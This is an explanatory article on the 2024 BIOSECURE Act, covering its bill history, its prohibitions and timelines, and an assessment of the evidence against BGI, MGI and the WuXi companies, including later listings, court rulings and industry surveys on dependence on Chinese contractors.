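# The 2024 BIOSECURE Act and its naming of BGI Group

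## What was the BIOSECURE Act, and what would it have done to the companies it named?

The BIOSECURE Act was a bill in the US Congress of 2023–2024 that would have kept federal money from certain Chinese biotechnology companies, five of which it named. The House of Representatives passed it in September 2024 by 306 votes to 81, but congressional leaders left it out of that year's defence bill (Axios, 2024), and it lapsed. A version without company names became law in December 2025.

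### The five companies and the government's lists

BGI, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute, is a Shenzhen-based group that sequences the DNA in biological samples. Axios called it the world's biggest genomics company in *House panel targets Chinese biotech companies*. MGI builds sequencing machines. *Biosecure Act Out of Key Defense Bill in Win for Chinese Biotech* (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) described MGI as a BGI spinoff and Complete Genomics as MGI's American subsidiary.

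In the findings that open the first House version of the *BIOSECURE Act* (2024), the drafters tried to settle how closely MGI still belongs to BGI. BGI bought Complete Genomics in 2013. MGI had described itself in filings with the American securities regulator as "part of the BGI" group, and a press report of April 2023 put the share of MGI held by BGI's founder, Wang Jian, at 47 percent. The drafters concluded that since MGI owns Complete Genomics, BGI owns it too. That does not strictly follow, because a founder's personal stake in MGI does not make BGI its owner. But the companies are related, and the drafters named all three anyway, so the weak inference made little difference to the bill.

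WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics are not part of BGI and do different work. They carry out research for drug companies and develop or make drugs for them under contract (the trade calls such a firm a CDMO). Manufacturing Chemist, in *BIOSECURE Act on track to curb Chinese biotech investment in the US*, called the WuXi companies "large forces" in both lines of business. The drafters plainly thought the two were linked, since their January 2024 findings against WuXi AppTec included a post formerly held by the chief executive of WuXi Biologics, which the bill did not yet name.

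The Defense Department's 1260H list contains Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It is named after a section of the defence law for fiscal year 2021, and the department updates it at least once a year, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026). The Commerce Department's Entity List contains foreign organisations to which Americans may export goods only under licence. Parts of BGI were on both lists before the BIOSECURE Act was introduced. Kharon's *Global Investors React to US Lawmakers Move to Ban Chinese Biotech Firms* dates the 1260H listing of BGI Genomics to 2022 and the Entity List entry for BGI Tech Solutions, a Hong Kong subsidiary, to 2023. By October 2025 the 1260H list also included MGI Tech and Forensic Genomics International, a BGI company, but not Complete Genomics or the WuXi firms, according to Ropes & Gray's *Senate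 Passes 2026 NDAA Including BIOSECURE Act Amendment* (2025).

The Entity List restricts what Americans may sell to a company. The BIOSECURE Act would have restricted what federal money could buy from one.

### From a defence-bill amendment to H.R. 8333

The idea first appeared in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets the Defense Department's budget and policies. Congress had passed one in each of the previous 62 years, according to the *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Because the law is so sure to pass, members often try to attach other bills to it. In July 2023 Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, filed an amendment, *SA 1022* (2023), that would have stopped the Defense Department from buying from BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics. The Senate's bill went forward without it, but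 the House's bill contained a BGI provision, section 1880, that covered all federal agencies. Representative Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House's select committee on China, had introduced that provision.

Late in 2023 the two men pressed the negotiators to keep section 1880 in the final law, as Fox News reported, but they failed. The final act instead required the Defense Department to determine whether biotechnology companies headquartered in China belonged on its list of military companies, according to a legal advisory republished on Mondaq.

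Three Senate bills followed in sixteen days, and their differences explain much of the final design. On 4 December 2023 Hagerty introduced *S. 3385* (2023), which named the three BGI-linked companies and gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to decide about WuXi AppTec and a smaller firm, AxBio. A day later Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced the *Safeguarding American Genetic Data Act of 2023*. His bill set out three criteria for a company of concern and, instead of banning any company by name, gave a group of officials under the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 180 days to determine whether BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics met them. Agencies could also have kept using their existing equipment until it wore out.

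On 20 December the two senators combined their approaches in *S. 3558* (2023), which named some firms, as Hagerty had done, and applied Peters's criteria to all others. The bill itself would now ban WuXi AppTec, which Hagerty had only wanted the Pentagon to examine two weeks before. On 25 January 2024 Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the select committee's senior Democrat, introduced nearly the same operative text in the House as H.R. 7085, with the findings and the title "BIOSECURE Act". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put BGI in the headline of *Bill to Ban Foreign Adversary Biotech Companies, including BGI Group* (2024) and described WuXi AppTec as "another PLA-affiliated firm", referring to the Chinese army.

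The first versions of the BIOSECURE Act named four companies: BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics and WuXi AppTec. The bill did not name WuXi Biologics until May 2024, but its sponsors Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi, Peters and Hagerty had already asked three cabinet secretaries, in a letter on 12 February, to consider both WuXi firms for their departments' lists.

Gallagher left Congress that spring, as McGuireWoods Consulting noted in *Congress Moves Closer to Considering the BioSecure Act* (2024). Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican and physician, took over as lead sponsor and introduced H.R. 8333 on 10 May with Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, the select committee's new chairman. In its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Wenstrup Introduce Bipartisan BIOSECURE Act* (2024), the House Select Committee accused BGI of using people's DNA without consent in projects with the Chinese military. The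 House Oversight Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8333* (2024), dated 13 May, was a complete replacement for the bill's text and named all five companies.

The substitute also narrowed the bill in two ways. Under the January bill, any company "subject to the jurisdiction" of the Chinese government met the first of the three criteria, which presumably meant every company in China. In May the drafters replaced that phrase with a test of government direction and control. They applied the same test to the named companies' subsidiaries, parents and affiliates, which the January bill had covered automatically. This may be part of why WuXi Biologics was named separately, since the ban would no longer have been certain to cover it as an affiliate of WuXi AppTec.

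The Senate bill never incorporated these changes. A Senate committee approved an amended S. 3558 in March 2024 and formally reported it in September under a new title, the *Prohibiting Foreign Access to American Genetic Information Act*. The Senate text still named four companies, according to the law firm Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Act Timeline*, and it protected existing contracts without an end date.

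### What the House-passed text would have prohibited

The *BIOSECURE Act* that the House passed on 9 September 2024 contains three prohibitions, all based on the legal term "biotechnology company of concern".

The act would have barred federal agencies from buying or otherwise obtaining biotechnology equipment or services from the companies it named. For example, a military hospital could not have ordered an MGI sequencer, and a government laboratory could not have sent samples to BGI.

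The second prohibition would have barred agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with any firm that would perform it using a listed company's equipment or services acquired after the ban took effect. A firm would also have been ineligible if it signed a supply contract that it knew, or had reason to believe, would bring a listed company's products into the federal work.

Finally, the Act would have barred agencies from providing grants or loans to buy or use a listed company's equipment or services, and barred recipients from spending the money that way. It would also have barred the use of grant money for contracts with firms that the contractor rule excluded.

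The drafters defined equipment and services very widely. Equipment included genetic sequencers, mass spectrometers, the PCR machines that copy DNA, and anything else designed to research or produce biological materials, along with the necessary software. Services included data storage, disease detection, genealogy and advice on using the machines. OMB could add further items on national security grounds. A definition of "contract" added in May limited the second prohibition to contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. In practice, that still means nearly all federal purchases of goods and services, as the trade association MichBio explained in *House Approves BIOSECURE Act*.

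The bill let an agency head who needed a banned product waive the prohibition case by case, with the approval of OMB's director in coordination with the Secretary of Defense. The agency head had to justify the waiver to Congress within 30 days. A waiver could last up to 365 days, and the agency could extend it once, by up to 180 days, if national security required it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added the same two periods in the Senate bill to get a maximum of 545 days.

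The permanent exceptions covered:

- intelligence activities;
- health care abroad for federal employees, including soldiers, and for some contractors' staff;
- human genetic and related data that someone had lawfully compiled and that was on sale or open to the public.

Chris Meekins, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told clients in January 2024 that with such broad exemptions the bill might have no "substantive impact even if it becomes law". That seems too strong, because the exceptions would not have helped an ordinary American laboratory or drug plant, and the general waiver would have expired after a year and a half.

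The May version of the bill also added a safe harbour for equipment and services that a company of concern had formerly provided but no longer did. If MGI had sold a line of instruments to an unlisted manufacturer, customers could have bought those instruments with federal money again. The safe harbour did not cover companies themselves. Complete Genomics would have remained a company of concern even under a new American owner, because the bill listed it by name without conditions.

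### Named by Congress or listed by OMB

One of the two ways a company could fall under these prohibitions was for Congress to name it in the statute, as it would have done with the five. Senator Roger Marshall's office called this a "fast-track ban" in *Marshall, Peters, Hagerty, Gallagher & Krishnamoorthi Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*.

Every other company would have gone through OMB, working from a list of suggestions that the Secretary of Defense drew up with seven other senior officials. OMB had to find three things:

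1. The company is under the direction or control of a foreign adversary's government, or operates on its behalf. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
2. It is involved "to any extent" in making, distributing, providing or procuring biotechnology equipment or services.
3. It poses a risk to national security because it works with or has support from the adversary's military, police or intelligence services, or hands that government genetic and related biological data, or obtains such data from people without their express and informed consent.

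Under the third criterion any one of the grounds was enough.

A company on the OMB route had some protection. OMB had to notify it, identify the criteria it had relied on, and disclose the underlying information as far as security allowed. The company then had 90 days to submit evidence and arguments against the designation. OMB also had to tell the company, where practicable, what changes might get the designation lifted. OMB could not publish the company's name until it had reviewed the reply and made a final decision.

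Subsection (f)(5)(C) exempts BGI and the other four companies named in the statute from the provisions on notice and reply. OMB would not have had to find that BGI met the three criteria, and BGI would have had no procedure for arguing that it did not. There also seems to have been no administrative way for the companies to be removed. OMB was to review its list every year, but the statute's own definition named the five companies, so on a plain reading only Congress could have removed them.

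### How the dates would have fallen

Under the House text, OMB would first have had to issue guidance, and the council that maintains the federal purchasing rules would then have had to amend them, each within a set time. The ban would have started after a further waiting period, counted from the amendment.

| Step | The five named companies | Companies listed by OMB |
|---|---|---|
| OMB publishes its list | not needed | 1 January 2026 |
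| OMB issues guidance | 1 May 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Council amends the purchasing rules | 1 May 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| Ban begins | 30 June 2026 | 27 December 2027 |
| Protection for older contracts ends | 1 January 2032 | 30 June 2032 |

The January version would have taken effect much sooner. It tied the start of the ban on the named companies to OMB's guidance, or to the deadline for that guidance if OMB was late, so the ban would have begun by 30 June 2025. It had no grandfather clause. The House added one in May, after drug companies warned about their supply chains. Under that clause, contracts involving the named companies could run until 1 January 2032 if they were signed before the ban took effect.

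A university that held a federal research grant and had bought an MGI sequencer in 2024 would have been unaffected until 30 June 2026. From that day, it could not have used the grant to buy anything from MGI, including the chemicals the machine consumes, or charged the machine's use to the grant. The grandfather clause would not have helped, because it suspended the contractor rule and the matching rule for contracts paid out of grants, subsections (a)(2) and (b)(2), but not the rule against buying or using listed equipment with grant money, (b)(1). The May 2024 revision added the word "use"; the January bill had barred recipients only from procuring or obtaining such equipment. The revision therefore made the bill harsher for these laboratories while giving drug makers more time. The officials who wrote the rules might have interpreted "use" more narrowly. Otherwise, the university could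 have sought a waiver, lasting until late December 2027 at the latest, or moved the sequencer to work paid for with other money.

The grandfather clause also did not cover agencies' direct purchases. A federal laboratory with a long-term supply agreement with MGI would have had to stop taking deliveries on 30 June 2026, however old the agreement was. The laboratory could have kept using the machines it already owned, because the rule for agencies applied only to procuring and obtaining.

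The drug maker has an easier time. Suppose it sells the government a vaccine whose active ingredient WuXi Biologics makes under a 2023 agreement. That agreement predates the ban, so it is exempt until the end of 2031. Until then, the drug maker can keep using WuXi's ingredient and can renew its federal contract. Options that the two firms had already negotiated count as part of the old agreement. But if the drug maker signs a new agreement with WuXi Biologics in September 2026, intending to use the output in the same vaccine, no agency may renew the federal contract or award the drug maker another for that work. The exemption's end date was fixed but the start of the ban was not, so any delay in the purchasing rules would have shortened the five and a half years between them.

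The restrictions would have applied only where federal money was involved. A drug maker could have kept WuXi Biologics as the supplier of a medicine it sold privately and still kept a vaccine contract with the government. Earlier versions were broader. Under Hagerty's bill of December 2023, an agency could not have contracted with a firm that used newly acquired BGI or MGI equipment for any purpose. The January 2024 text excluded firms that entered "any contract" requiring direct use of a listed company's products, which, read literally, covered purely private business. The May text limited the exclusion to products used in performing the federal contract. A start-up funded by venture capital could therefore have hired WuXi Biologics in 2033 as lawfully as in 2023, at least until it wanted to sell the resulting drug to the government.

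## Why was BGI named, and how strong was the evidence?

The bill's sponsors said that BGI gathers genetic data on a vast scale, works with the Chinese military, took part in the repression of the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region), holds Americans' data, and would have to hand data over if the Chinese authorities demanded it. BGI's own published research supports the first two charges well. The public evidence is weakest for the charge that it holds Americans' data.

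### Eight million prenatal tests

The fullest public evidence is Reuters' July 2021 investigation, *Chinese gene company using prenatal tests to harvest data from millions*. The reporters reviewed more than 100 documents, including research papers and marketing material. They found, on an online programmers' forum, the computer instructions that BGI uses to process its test data. They also interviewed more than two dozen scientists and legal experts, and four women in Poland, Spain and Thailand who had taken the prenatal test.

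The test is called NIFTY, for "Non-Invasive Fetal TrisomY". About ten weeks into a pregnancy, a clinic takes blood from the mother, and BGI sequences the DNA in it to look for conditions such as Down's syndrome in the fetus. The blood also contains the mother's own DNA. Dennis Lo, the Hong Kong scientist who pioneered the technique, told Reuters that such tests read about a tenth of her genome. BGI's code also recorded her country, height, weight and medical history, but not her name.

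By 2021 more than 8 million women had taken BGI's prenatal tests, which the company sold in at least 52 countries. The 8 million include women in China, and BGI would not say how many lived elsewhere. Reuters traced data from at least 500 of the women, some of them outside China, to the China National GeneBank, a database that the Chinese government funds and BGI runs. BGI confirmed that it had stored foreign women's data there and said that it deletes overseas customers' data within five years.

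The sponsors were right about the scale on which BGI re-uses data from its prenatal tests. In one study, its researchers re-analysed 1.93 million tests from 2016 and 2017 and found 542 women with anomalies that might indicate cancer, including customers in Spain and Slovenia. BGI had processed 2.5 million tests in total by the end of 2017, so the study covered most of them. Other companies that sell prenatal tests also re-use data for research, but scientists and ethicists told Reuters that none did so on BGI's scale.

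### Research with military hospitals

Reuters found that BGI had published at least a dozen joint studies of the tests with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) since 2010. That year BGI signed a research agreement with the PLA General Hospital in Beijing, and in April 2011 the hospital's head of obstetrics began a trial of NIFTY with BGI on 3,000 women. BGI also had a joint laboratory at the Third Military Medical University in Chongqing, where the government paid for some of the work as a "Military Medicine Innovation Project". BGI used a military supercomputer for one large study of the test data.

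Some of the joint research was about soldiers. BGI and the PLA General Hospital looked for genes linked to hearing loss, and the hospital also works on deafness soldiers get from weapons training. BGI and the Chongqing university studied whether drugs could protect Han Chinese, China's ethnic majority, from brain injury at high altitude. Those papers refer to troops stationed in Tibet and Xinjiang.

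Most of this work is ordinary medicine, such as an army hospital's trial of a Down's syndrome test, and is not evidence of a weapons programme. But it does support the sponsors' charge that BGI works with the Chinese military, which it did for at least a decade. BGI researchers are listed as authors on the papers, and BGI did not respond when Reuters asked about the collaboration.

### Did the women consent, and were any of them American?

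Krishnamoorthi, the bill's senior Democratic sponsor in the House, said that BGI had taken genetic data without consent and that the data included Americans' data. Both statements go beyond what Reuters found.

All four women Reuters interviewed had signed forms allowing BGI to store their genetic data and use it for research. Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken its privacy agreements or any regulation. BGI says that it always gets signed consent in advance and that it cannot match the data to identifiable people.

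The women had not understood that their data could end up in China. One of them, an office administrator in Poland, had agreed that BGI could send her sample to Hong Kong and keep her data. The form did not tell her where BGI would keep the data, or make clear that the company's headquarters and research base are in Shenzhen. She said she would have chosen a different test if she had known that and understood how much further research BGI does. So "without consent" does not accurately describe these women's cases, but "without informed consent" would have been a fair complaint. The sponsors had an argument under the bill's own criteria for listing other companies, which used the phrase "express and informed consent".

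The claim about Americans is harder to defend. BGI did not sell NIFTY in the United States, so the Reuters findings do not support it, except for the occasional American who took the test abroad. BGI says it does not serve patients in the United States and has no access to Americans' genetic data (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, Associated Press).

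BGI's flat denial is open to some doubt. It has an American affiliate, Complete Genomics, and told Reuters that it collaborates with research organisations in the United States, so it had ways of obtaining American samples. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the federal office that issues public warnings about foreign spying, has urged American health institutions to weigh the risks before sharing genetic data with Chinese companies. None of this shows that BGI holds a large store of Americans' DNA, let alone that it took the DNA without consent.

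Gallagher went furthest, suggesting when he introduced the bill that the Chinese Communist Party might use BGI's data to develop a bioweapon against Americans. This was conjecture, but others had raised similar concerns before him. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory panel, warned that the genomic data BGI was collecting and analysing with AI could bring China economic and military advantages, potentially including pathogens engineered to target Americans. A year earlier, scientific and medical experts had told the Director of National Intelligence that an adversary could exploit a population's genetic susceptibility to a disease. Both groups were describing future possibilities. The Reuters reporters catalogued BGI's military research in some detail but described no work on weapons.

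### What Chinese law allows

A 2017 law requires all Chinese organisations to assist the country's intelligence services. Anna Puglisi, who had been the US government's counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told Reuters that the state "can really compel" companies to cooperate. The privacy policy on the NIFTY website allowed BGI to share data when this was "directly relevant to national security or national defense security" in China.

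BGI says that the authorities have never asked for NIFTY data for such purposes and that it has never provided any. Reuters did not report any case in which either had happened. But the bill's sponsors claimed only that the state could demand the data, and BGI's own policy supports that claim.

This argument applies to every company in China, so it cannot explain why Congress should name BGI and leave out thousands of others. BGI differs from most of them in the amount of data it holds and its record of military research. It is also closer to the state than most private firms, because the Shenzhen city government and Beijing's largest state investment vehicle took stakes in it in 2014. Moolenaar called BGI "China's state-controlled DNA collection company" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). That claim is stronger than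 the public evidence supports, since a state investor need not have control. BGI has long stressed that it is privately owned.

### The Uyghurs and the government's findings

Published research provides little evidence linking BGI to repression in Xinjiang. In a 2018 paper in the journal *Cell*, BGI's researchers used 141,000 prenatal tests to study the Chinese population, including genetic differences between the Han majority and minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans. Other Chinese researchers later used the data to study how Uyghurs respond to drugs. This research is population genetics, not police work, though one can object to it given how the Chinese government treats Uyghurs. To support the charge of repression, the bill's sponsors had to rely on findings by the executive branch.

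In July 2020, the Commerce Department put two BGI subsidiaries, Xinjiang Silk Road BGI and Beijing Liuhe BGI, on the Entity List. It cited China's "abusive DNA collection and analysis schemes to repress its citizens". BGI denied taking part in any human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and China's foreign ministry said that health check-ups of Uyghurs there did not involve collecting DNA.

In March 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that keeps the list, added BGI Research, BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) and Forensic Genomics International to it. The Bureau wrote that their collection and analysis of genetic data posed "a significant risk of contributing to monitoring and surveillance" by the Chinese government, which had used such surveillance to repress ethnic minorities. It also cited "a significant risk of diversion to China's military programs". BGI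 Group disagreed with the decision, saying that misinformation may have influenced it and that it was willing to clarify matters.

The 2023 wording is more cautious than the charge the sponsors based on it. The bureau found a risk that the three companies would contribute to surveillance, not that they had done so. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in harmful activities or may become so. The bureau did not set out those facts in its rule. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a company can stay on the list even if some members no longer think it belongs there.

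The Defense Department's listings concern links to the Chinese military. The department put BGI Genomics, the group's publicly traded subsidiary, on its 1260H list in 2022. MGI and Forensic Genomics International were on the January 2025 list. In June 2026 the department listed BGI Group and seven subsidiaries, including Complete Genomics, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* describes as a new addition.

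The Department of Defense used two sentences to explain why it designated BGI Group and MGI in its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It said BGI Group was affiliated with the PLA and China's industry ministry, and had knowingly received government assistance connected with military planning. According to the department, MGI was affiliated directly with the ministry and indirectly with the PLA and the agency that oversees defence science, and had received state help as a "Single Champion", a title the Chinese government gives to leading manufacturers.

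The department gave no evidence for any of this in the notice. But since December 2024 the law has defined Chinese military companies to include any company "affiliated with" the PLA, meaning one that has a "close formal or informal association" with it. A dozen joint studies and a shared laboratory seem to meet that test easily, though the case against MGI is weaker.

The latest and broadest finding came on 28 October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security put BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI on its list under the 2021 Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. From the next day, customs officers would presume that anything the three companies made was the product of forced labour and turn it away unless the importer could prove otherwise. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), officials found that all three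 had worked with the Xinjiang government to recruit, move or receive forced labour or members of persecuted groups, and that BGI Group and BGI Genomics had also obtained material from Xinjiang or from government labour schemes.

Those are grave findings, but the evidence the department described concerned surveillance rather than forced labour. The department cited "credible information, including corporate and government reporting" that the companies had supported genetic testing in Xinjiang, and it argued that such testing helps the Chinese government monitor and repress minorities. This does not show that BGI used forced workers, and the department's announcement, as Newsroom America and Tang reported it, included no example of a factory or a transfer of labourers.

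BGI Group replied that it "has not engaged in any form of forced labor". BGI Genomics issued a similar denial, and MGI called the allegations unfounded and said it would seek removal from the list, according to *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting; ‘forced labor’ allegations absurd* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation".

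American officials under three administrations, counting Donald Trump's two terms separately, have linked BGI to the treatment of the Uyghurs. That carries some weight, since they may have seen intelligence that the public has not. But outsiders can't check BGI's role in Xinjiang the way they can check its military research, which appears in journals.

### The case against the WuXi companies

The sponsors' February 2024 letter about the two WuXi companies rested mainly on alleged military ties, including a post that WuXi Biologics' chief executive had once held at a Chinese military medical academy. Critics also linked WuXi AppTec to an investment fund "explicitly created to support military-production enterprises", according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Is WuXi AppTec a ‘Chinese military company’ as the Pentagon alleges?*. WuXi AppTec responded that no government or military organisation owns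 or controls it, none of its directors or senior executives has military or party affiliations, and it takes no part in programmes that combine civilian and military industry.

According to press reports in March 2024, intelligence officials also told senators in a closed briefing early that year that WuXi AppTec had passed an American client's intellectual property to the Chinese authorities without permission. The company said it knew of no unauthorised transfer. If the accusation is true, it would matter more to drug companies than anything in the letter, but the officials' evidence remains secret.

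The military charge was eventually tested in public. The Defense Department left WuXi AppTec off its January 2025 list after the company had briefed officials and answered their questions. In June 2026 the department reversed that decision, writing that a Chinese state body indirectly owned the company and that it had indirect affiliations with the PLA and the defence-science agency. AFP's *WuXi AppTec sues Pentagon over blacklisting* reports that the company called this "clearly a mistake" and sued.

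On 7 August the judge blocked the listing. His opinion, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), is hard on the department:

- Officials had written that a fund run by a Chinese state aerospace company owned 5.32 percent of WuXi AppTec. Their sources in fact showed that the fund had put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares. By the company's calculation, this was a holding of about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of its equity.
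- They had described WuXi AppTec as a research partner of five Chinese universities. The document they cited listed it only as an outside laboratory in drug trials that other companies had arranged. The judge noted that the same document listed the University of Michigan in a more central role.
- The whole of the evidence for a link to the PLA was one more trial in that document. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk had applied to run it at the PLA General Hospital, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

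In the preliminary ruling, the judge found that the department's stated reasons were probably inadequate, but did not rule out that WuXi AppTec has military ties. In November the department took the company off the list (Barrie, 2026, *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list*), but reserved the right to list it again on other grounds (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*).

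The department gave its reasons for listing BGI in the same notice as its reasons for listing WuXi, and just as briefly. Nobody outside the government could have guessed from the notice how poor the work behind the WuXi entry was, so a place on the 1260H list is weak evidence by itself. However, comparing the two companies' ties to the PLA General Hospital supports the sponsors' view of BGI. WuXi's subsidiary was to process samples for somebody else's trial there, while BGI had a research agreement with the hospital, ran trials with its doctors and published the results with them.

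When the House voted in September 2024, BGI was the only one of the five named companies on either of the two main lists. The bill would have banned the other four even though neither the Commerce Department nor the Defense Department had published a finding against them. Officials have since listed MGI and Complete Genomics, which strengthens the sponsors' case in hindsight. They have still not added WuXi Biologics to the 1260H list, as Pharma Manufacturing's *Why wasn’t WuXi Biologics added to DoD’s 1260H List like WuXi AppTec?* discusses.

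| Company | September 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BGI | 1260H list (BGI Genomics); Entity List (five units) | 1260H list (BGI Group and subsidiaries); Entity List (units); forced-labour list (BGI Group and BGI Genomics) |
| MGI | neither | 1260H list; forced-labour list |
| Complete Genomics | neither | 1260H list, as a BGI subsidiary |
| WuXi AppTec | neither | none (on the 1260H list from June to November 2026) |
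| WuXi Biologics | neither | none |

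## Would the ban have disrupted American medicine, and how did the industry lobby?

WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics made drugs and drug ingredients for American patients, and drug companies would have needed years to replace the two firms. BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics were much less important to medical supply because their San Diego rival Illumina dominated the market for sequencing machines. The harm from a ban therefore depended mostly on how long drug makers had to stop using the WuXi companies, and the industry's main trade group eventually lobbied for more time.

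### How much American medicine depended on WuXi

WuXi AppTec earned 26.13 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion) from American customers in 2023, 65 percent of its total revenue of 40.34 billion yuan, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* (2024). Some press reports, including Fierce Pharma's *BIO survey to elucidate US biopharma's reliance on Chinese CDMOs* (2024), gave 26.1 billion yuan as the total, which understates its American revenue by a third. WuXi Biologics earned about 47 percent of its 17 billion yuan revenue in North America.

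Fierce Pharma, citing Bloomberg, reported that WuXi AppTec made the active ingredient of Mounjaro and Zepbound, Eli Lilly's diabetes and obesity drugs. A WuXi subsidiary helped make Amtagvi, the first T-cell therapy that American regulators approved for a solid tumour. According to BioSpace, a New York Times review of hundreds of pages of records found that WuXi made some or all of the main ingredients of multibillion-dollar drugs for leukaemia, lymphoma, obesity and HIV.

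The New York Times also gave the best-known figure, that WuXi has been involved with about a quarter of the drugs used in the United States. ChinaTalk's *The Empire of Wuxi* traces that estimate to WuXi itself. "Involved" could include a safety test that WuXi ran years before a drug reached the market. The figure can't mean that WuXi makes a quarter of American drugs, because only 61 of the 3,201 molecules in WuXi AppTec's development and manufacturing pipeline at the end of 2023 were commercial products, and American regulators have approved well over a thousand drugs.

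The research firm GlobalData got a much smaller number by counting American drugs with a partner among the five named companies. It found more than 120, according to BioSpace. About half were in clinical trials and a third were at an earlier stage, leaving perhaps 20 already on the market.

*Behind the Label* (Ezell, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, cited a Brookings Institution estimate that Chinese-made active ingredients go into at least a quarter of the volume of drugs sold in the United States, a separate figure from WuXi's quarter. Much of that volume is cheap, common medicine such as ibuprofen, 90 percent of which the United States imports from China. The bill did not name the companies that make these medicines, so unless OMB had later listed them, the ban would not have affected most of this trade. It would instead have affected newer drugs, especially those still in trials.

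It was also unclear at first which sales the ban would cover. In the spring of 2024, Fierce Pharma wrote that Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, counted as federal contracting, so the bill could shut a drug maker that used WuXi out of the American market. In May, the House added a definition of "contract" that removed most of that threat. The bill no longer covered Medicare and Medicaid, but it did cover supply agreements with the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Impact of the US BIOSECURE Act on Biopharmas, Contract Services and Investors* (2024). Even so, a company that sells the same pill to veterans' hospitals and ordinary pharmacies is unlikely to make it in two separate supply chains, so it might have had to drop WuXi for both.

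### Why sequencing was different

Illumina has about 80 percent of the market for DNA sequencers, according to Endpoints News. MGI received permission to sell its machines in the United States only in 2022, according to Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022). It therefore had little time to win American customers before Congress took up the bill. Element, another newcomer, was also challenging Illumina and offered to sequence three human genomes for $1,680.

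An American laboratory that lost access to MGI could therefore have bought from another supplier, unless it already owned MGI machines and needed the company's chemicals to run them. For other laboratories, the risk was that Illumina would have one fewer competitor and less reason to cut its prices. After the House vote, MGI warned in Global Times' *Chinese biotech firms refute US bill* (2024) that less competition would "drive up costs for our industry", but it did not predict a shortage.

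### What the industry surveys found

Three organisations surveyed the industry in spring 2024: the trade publication BioCentury, the consultancy L.E.K., and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the trade group for American biotech companies. BioCentury published its results in *Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech* (2024), and Fierce Pharma obtained a copy of BIO's report.

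| Survey | Dates in 2024 | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCentury | 19–21 March | 141 people at biotech companies, investors and other firms | 75% worked with Chinese contract manufacturers or genomics companies |
| BIO | closed about 3 May | 134 people at 124 drug companies, most with fewer than 250 employees | 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese contract manufacturer |
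| L.E.K. | 24 May–7 June | 73 people, about half in the US; 66% knew the bill and were willing to discuss it | 26% were looking to shift away from Chinese partners; 2% had started to leave the named companies |

In BIO's survey, 85 percent of respondents estimated that changing supplier would take between six months and six years for drugs in development, and 52 percent estimated two to eight years for drugs already on the market. The headline figure of "up to eight years" was the top of a range that about half of them chose. The estimates are broadly believable, since a drug maker has to find a plant with free capacity, run test batches there and get regulators to approve the change.

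Of the 106 respondents to BioCentury's survey who used Chinese contractors, 53 percent thought replacing them would be extremely difficult and 41 percent thought it challenging but manageable. Almost two thirds expected a substantial slowdown in their drug development, and another 28 percent expected a minor one. One respondent worried less about finding a non-Chinese manufacturer than about everyone looking for one at once, because small companies would lose out to large ones.

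BIO also asked how many patients a disruption might affect. About 18 percent of respondents said more than half a million, and about 20 percent said between 100,000 and half a million. BIO used the survey to warn Congress of harm to millions of patients. But the survey answers were companies' own guesses, and a patient whose drug is affected does not necessarily go without it.

None of the surveys was a random sample. Companies that relied on WuXi had the most reason to reply, and BIO had told its members that it wanted the results to inform policymakers, so members knew that high numbers would help them. Only about a tenth of BIO's roughly 1,200 members took part, but BioSpace reported the result as 79 percent of American biotech companies. BIO and BioCentury also asked about Chinese contractors in general, although the bill named only two Chinese contract manufacturers.

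The surveys show that about a hundred companies used Chinese contractors and expected trouble if they had to stop, but they cannot show how common this was across the industry or how many drugs would have run short. L.E.K.'s sample was even smaller, and its 2 percent was probably a single respondent.

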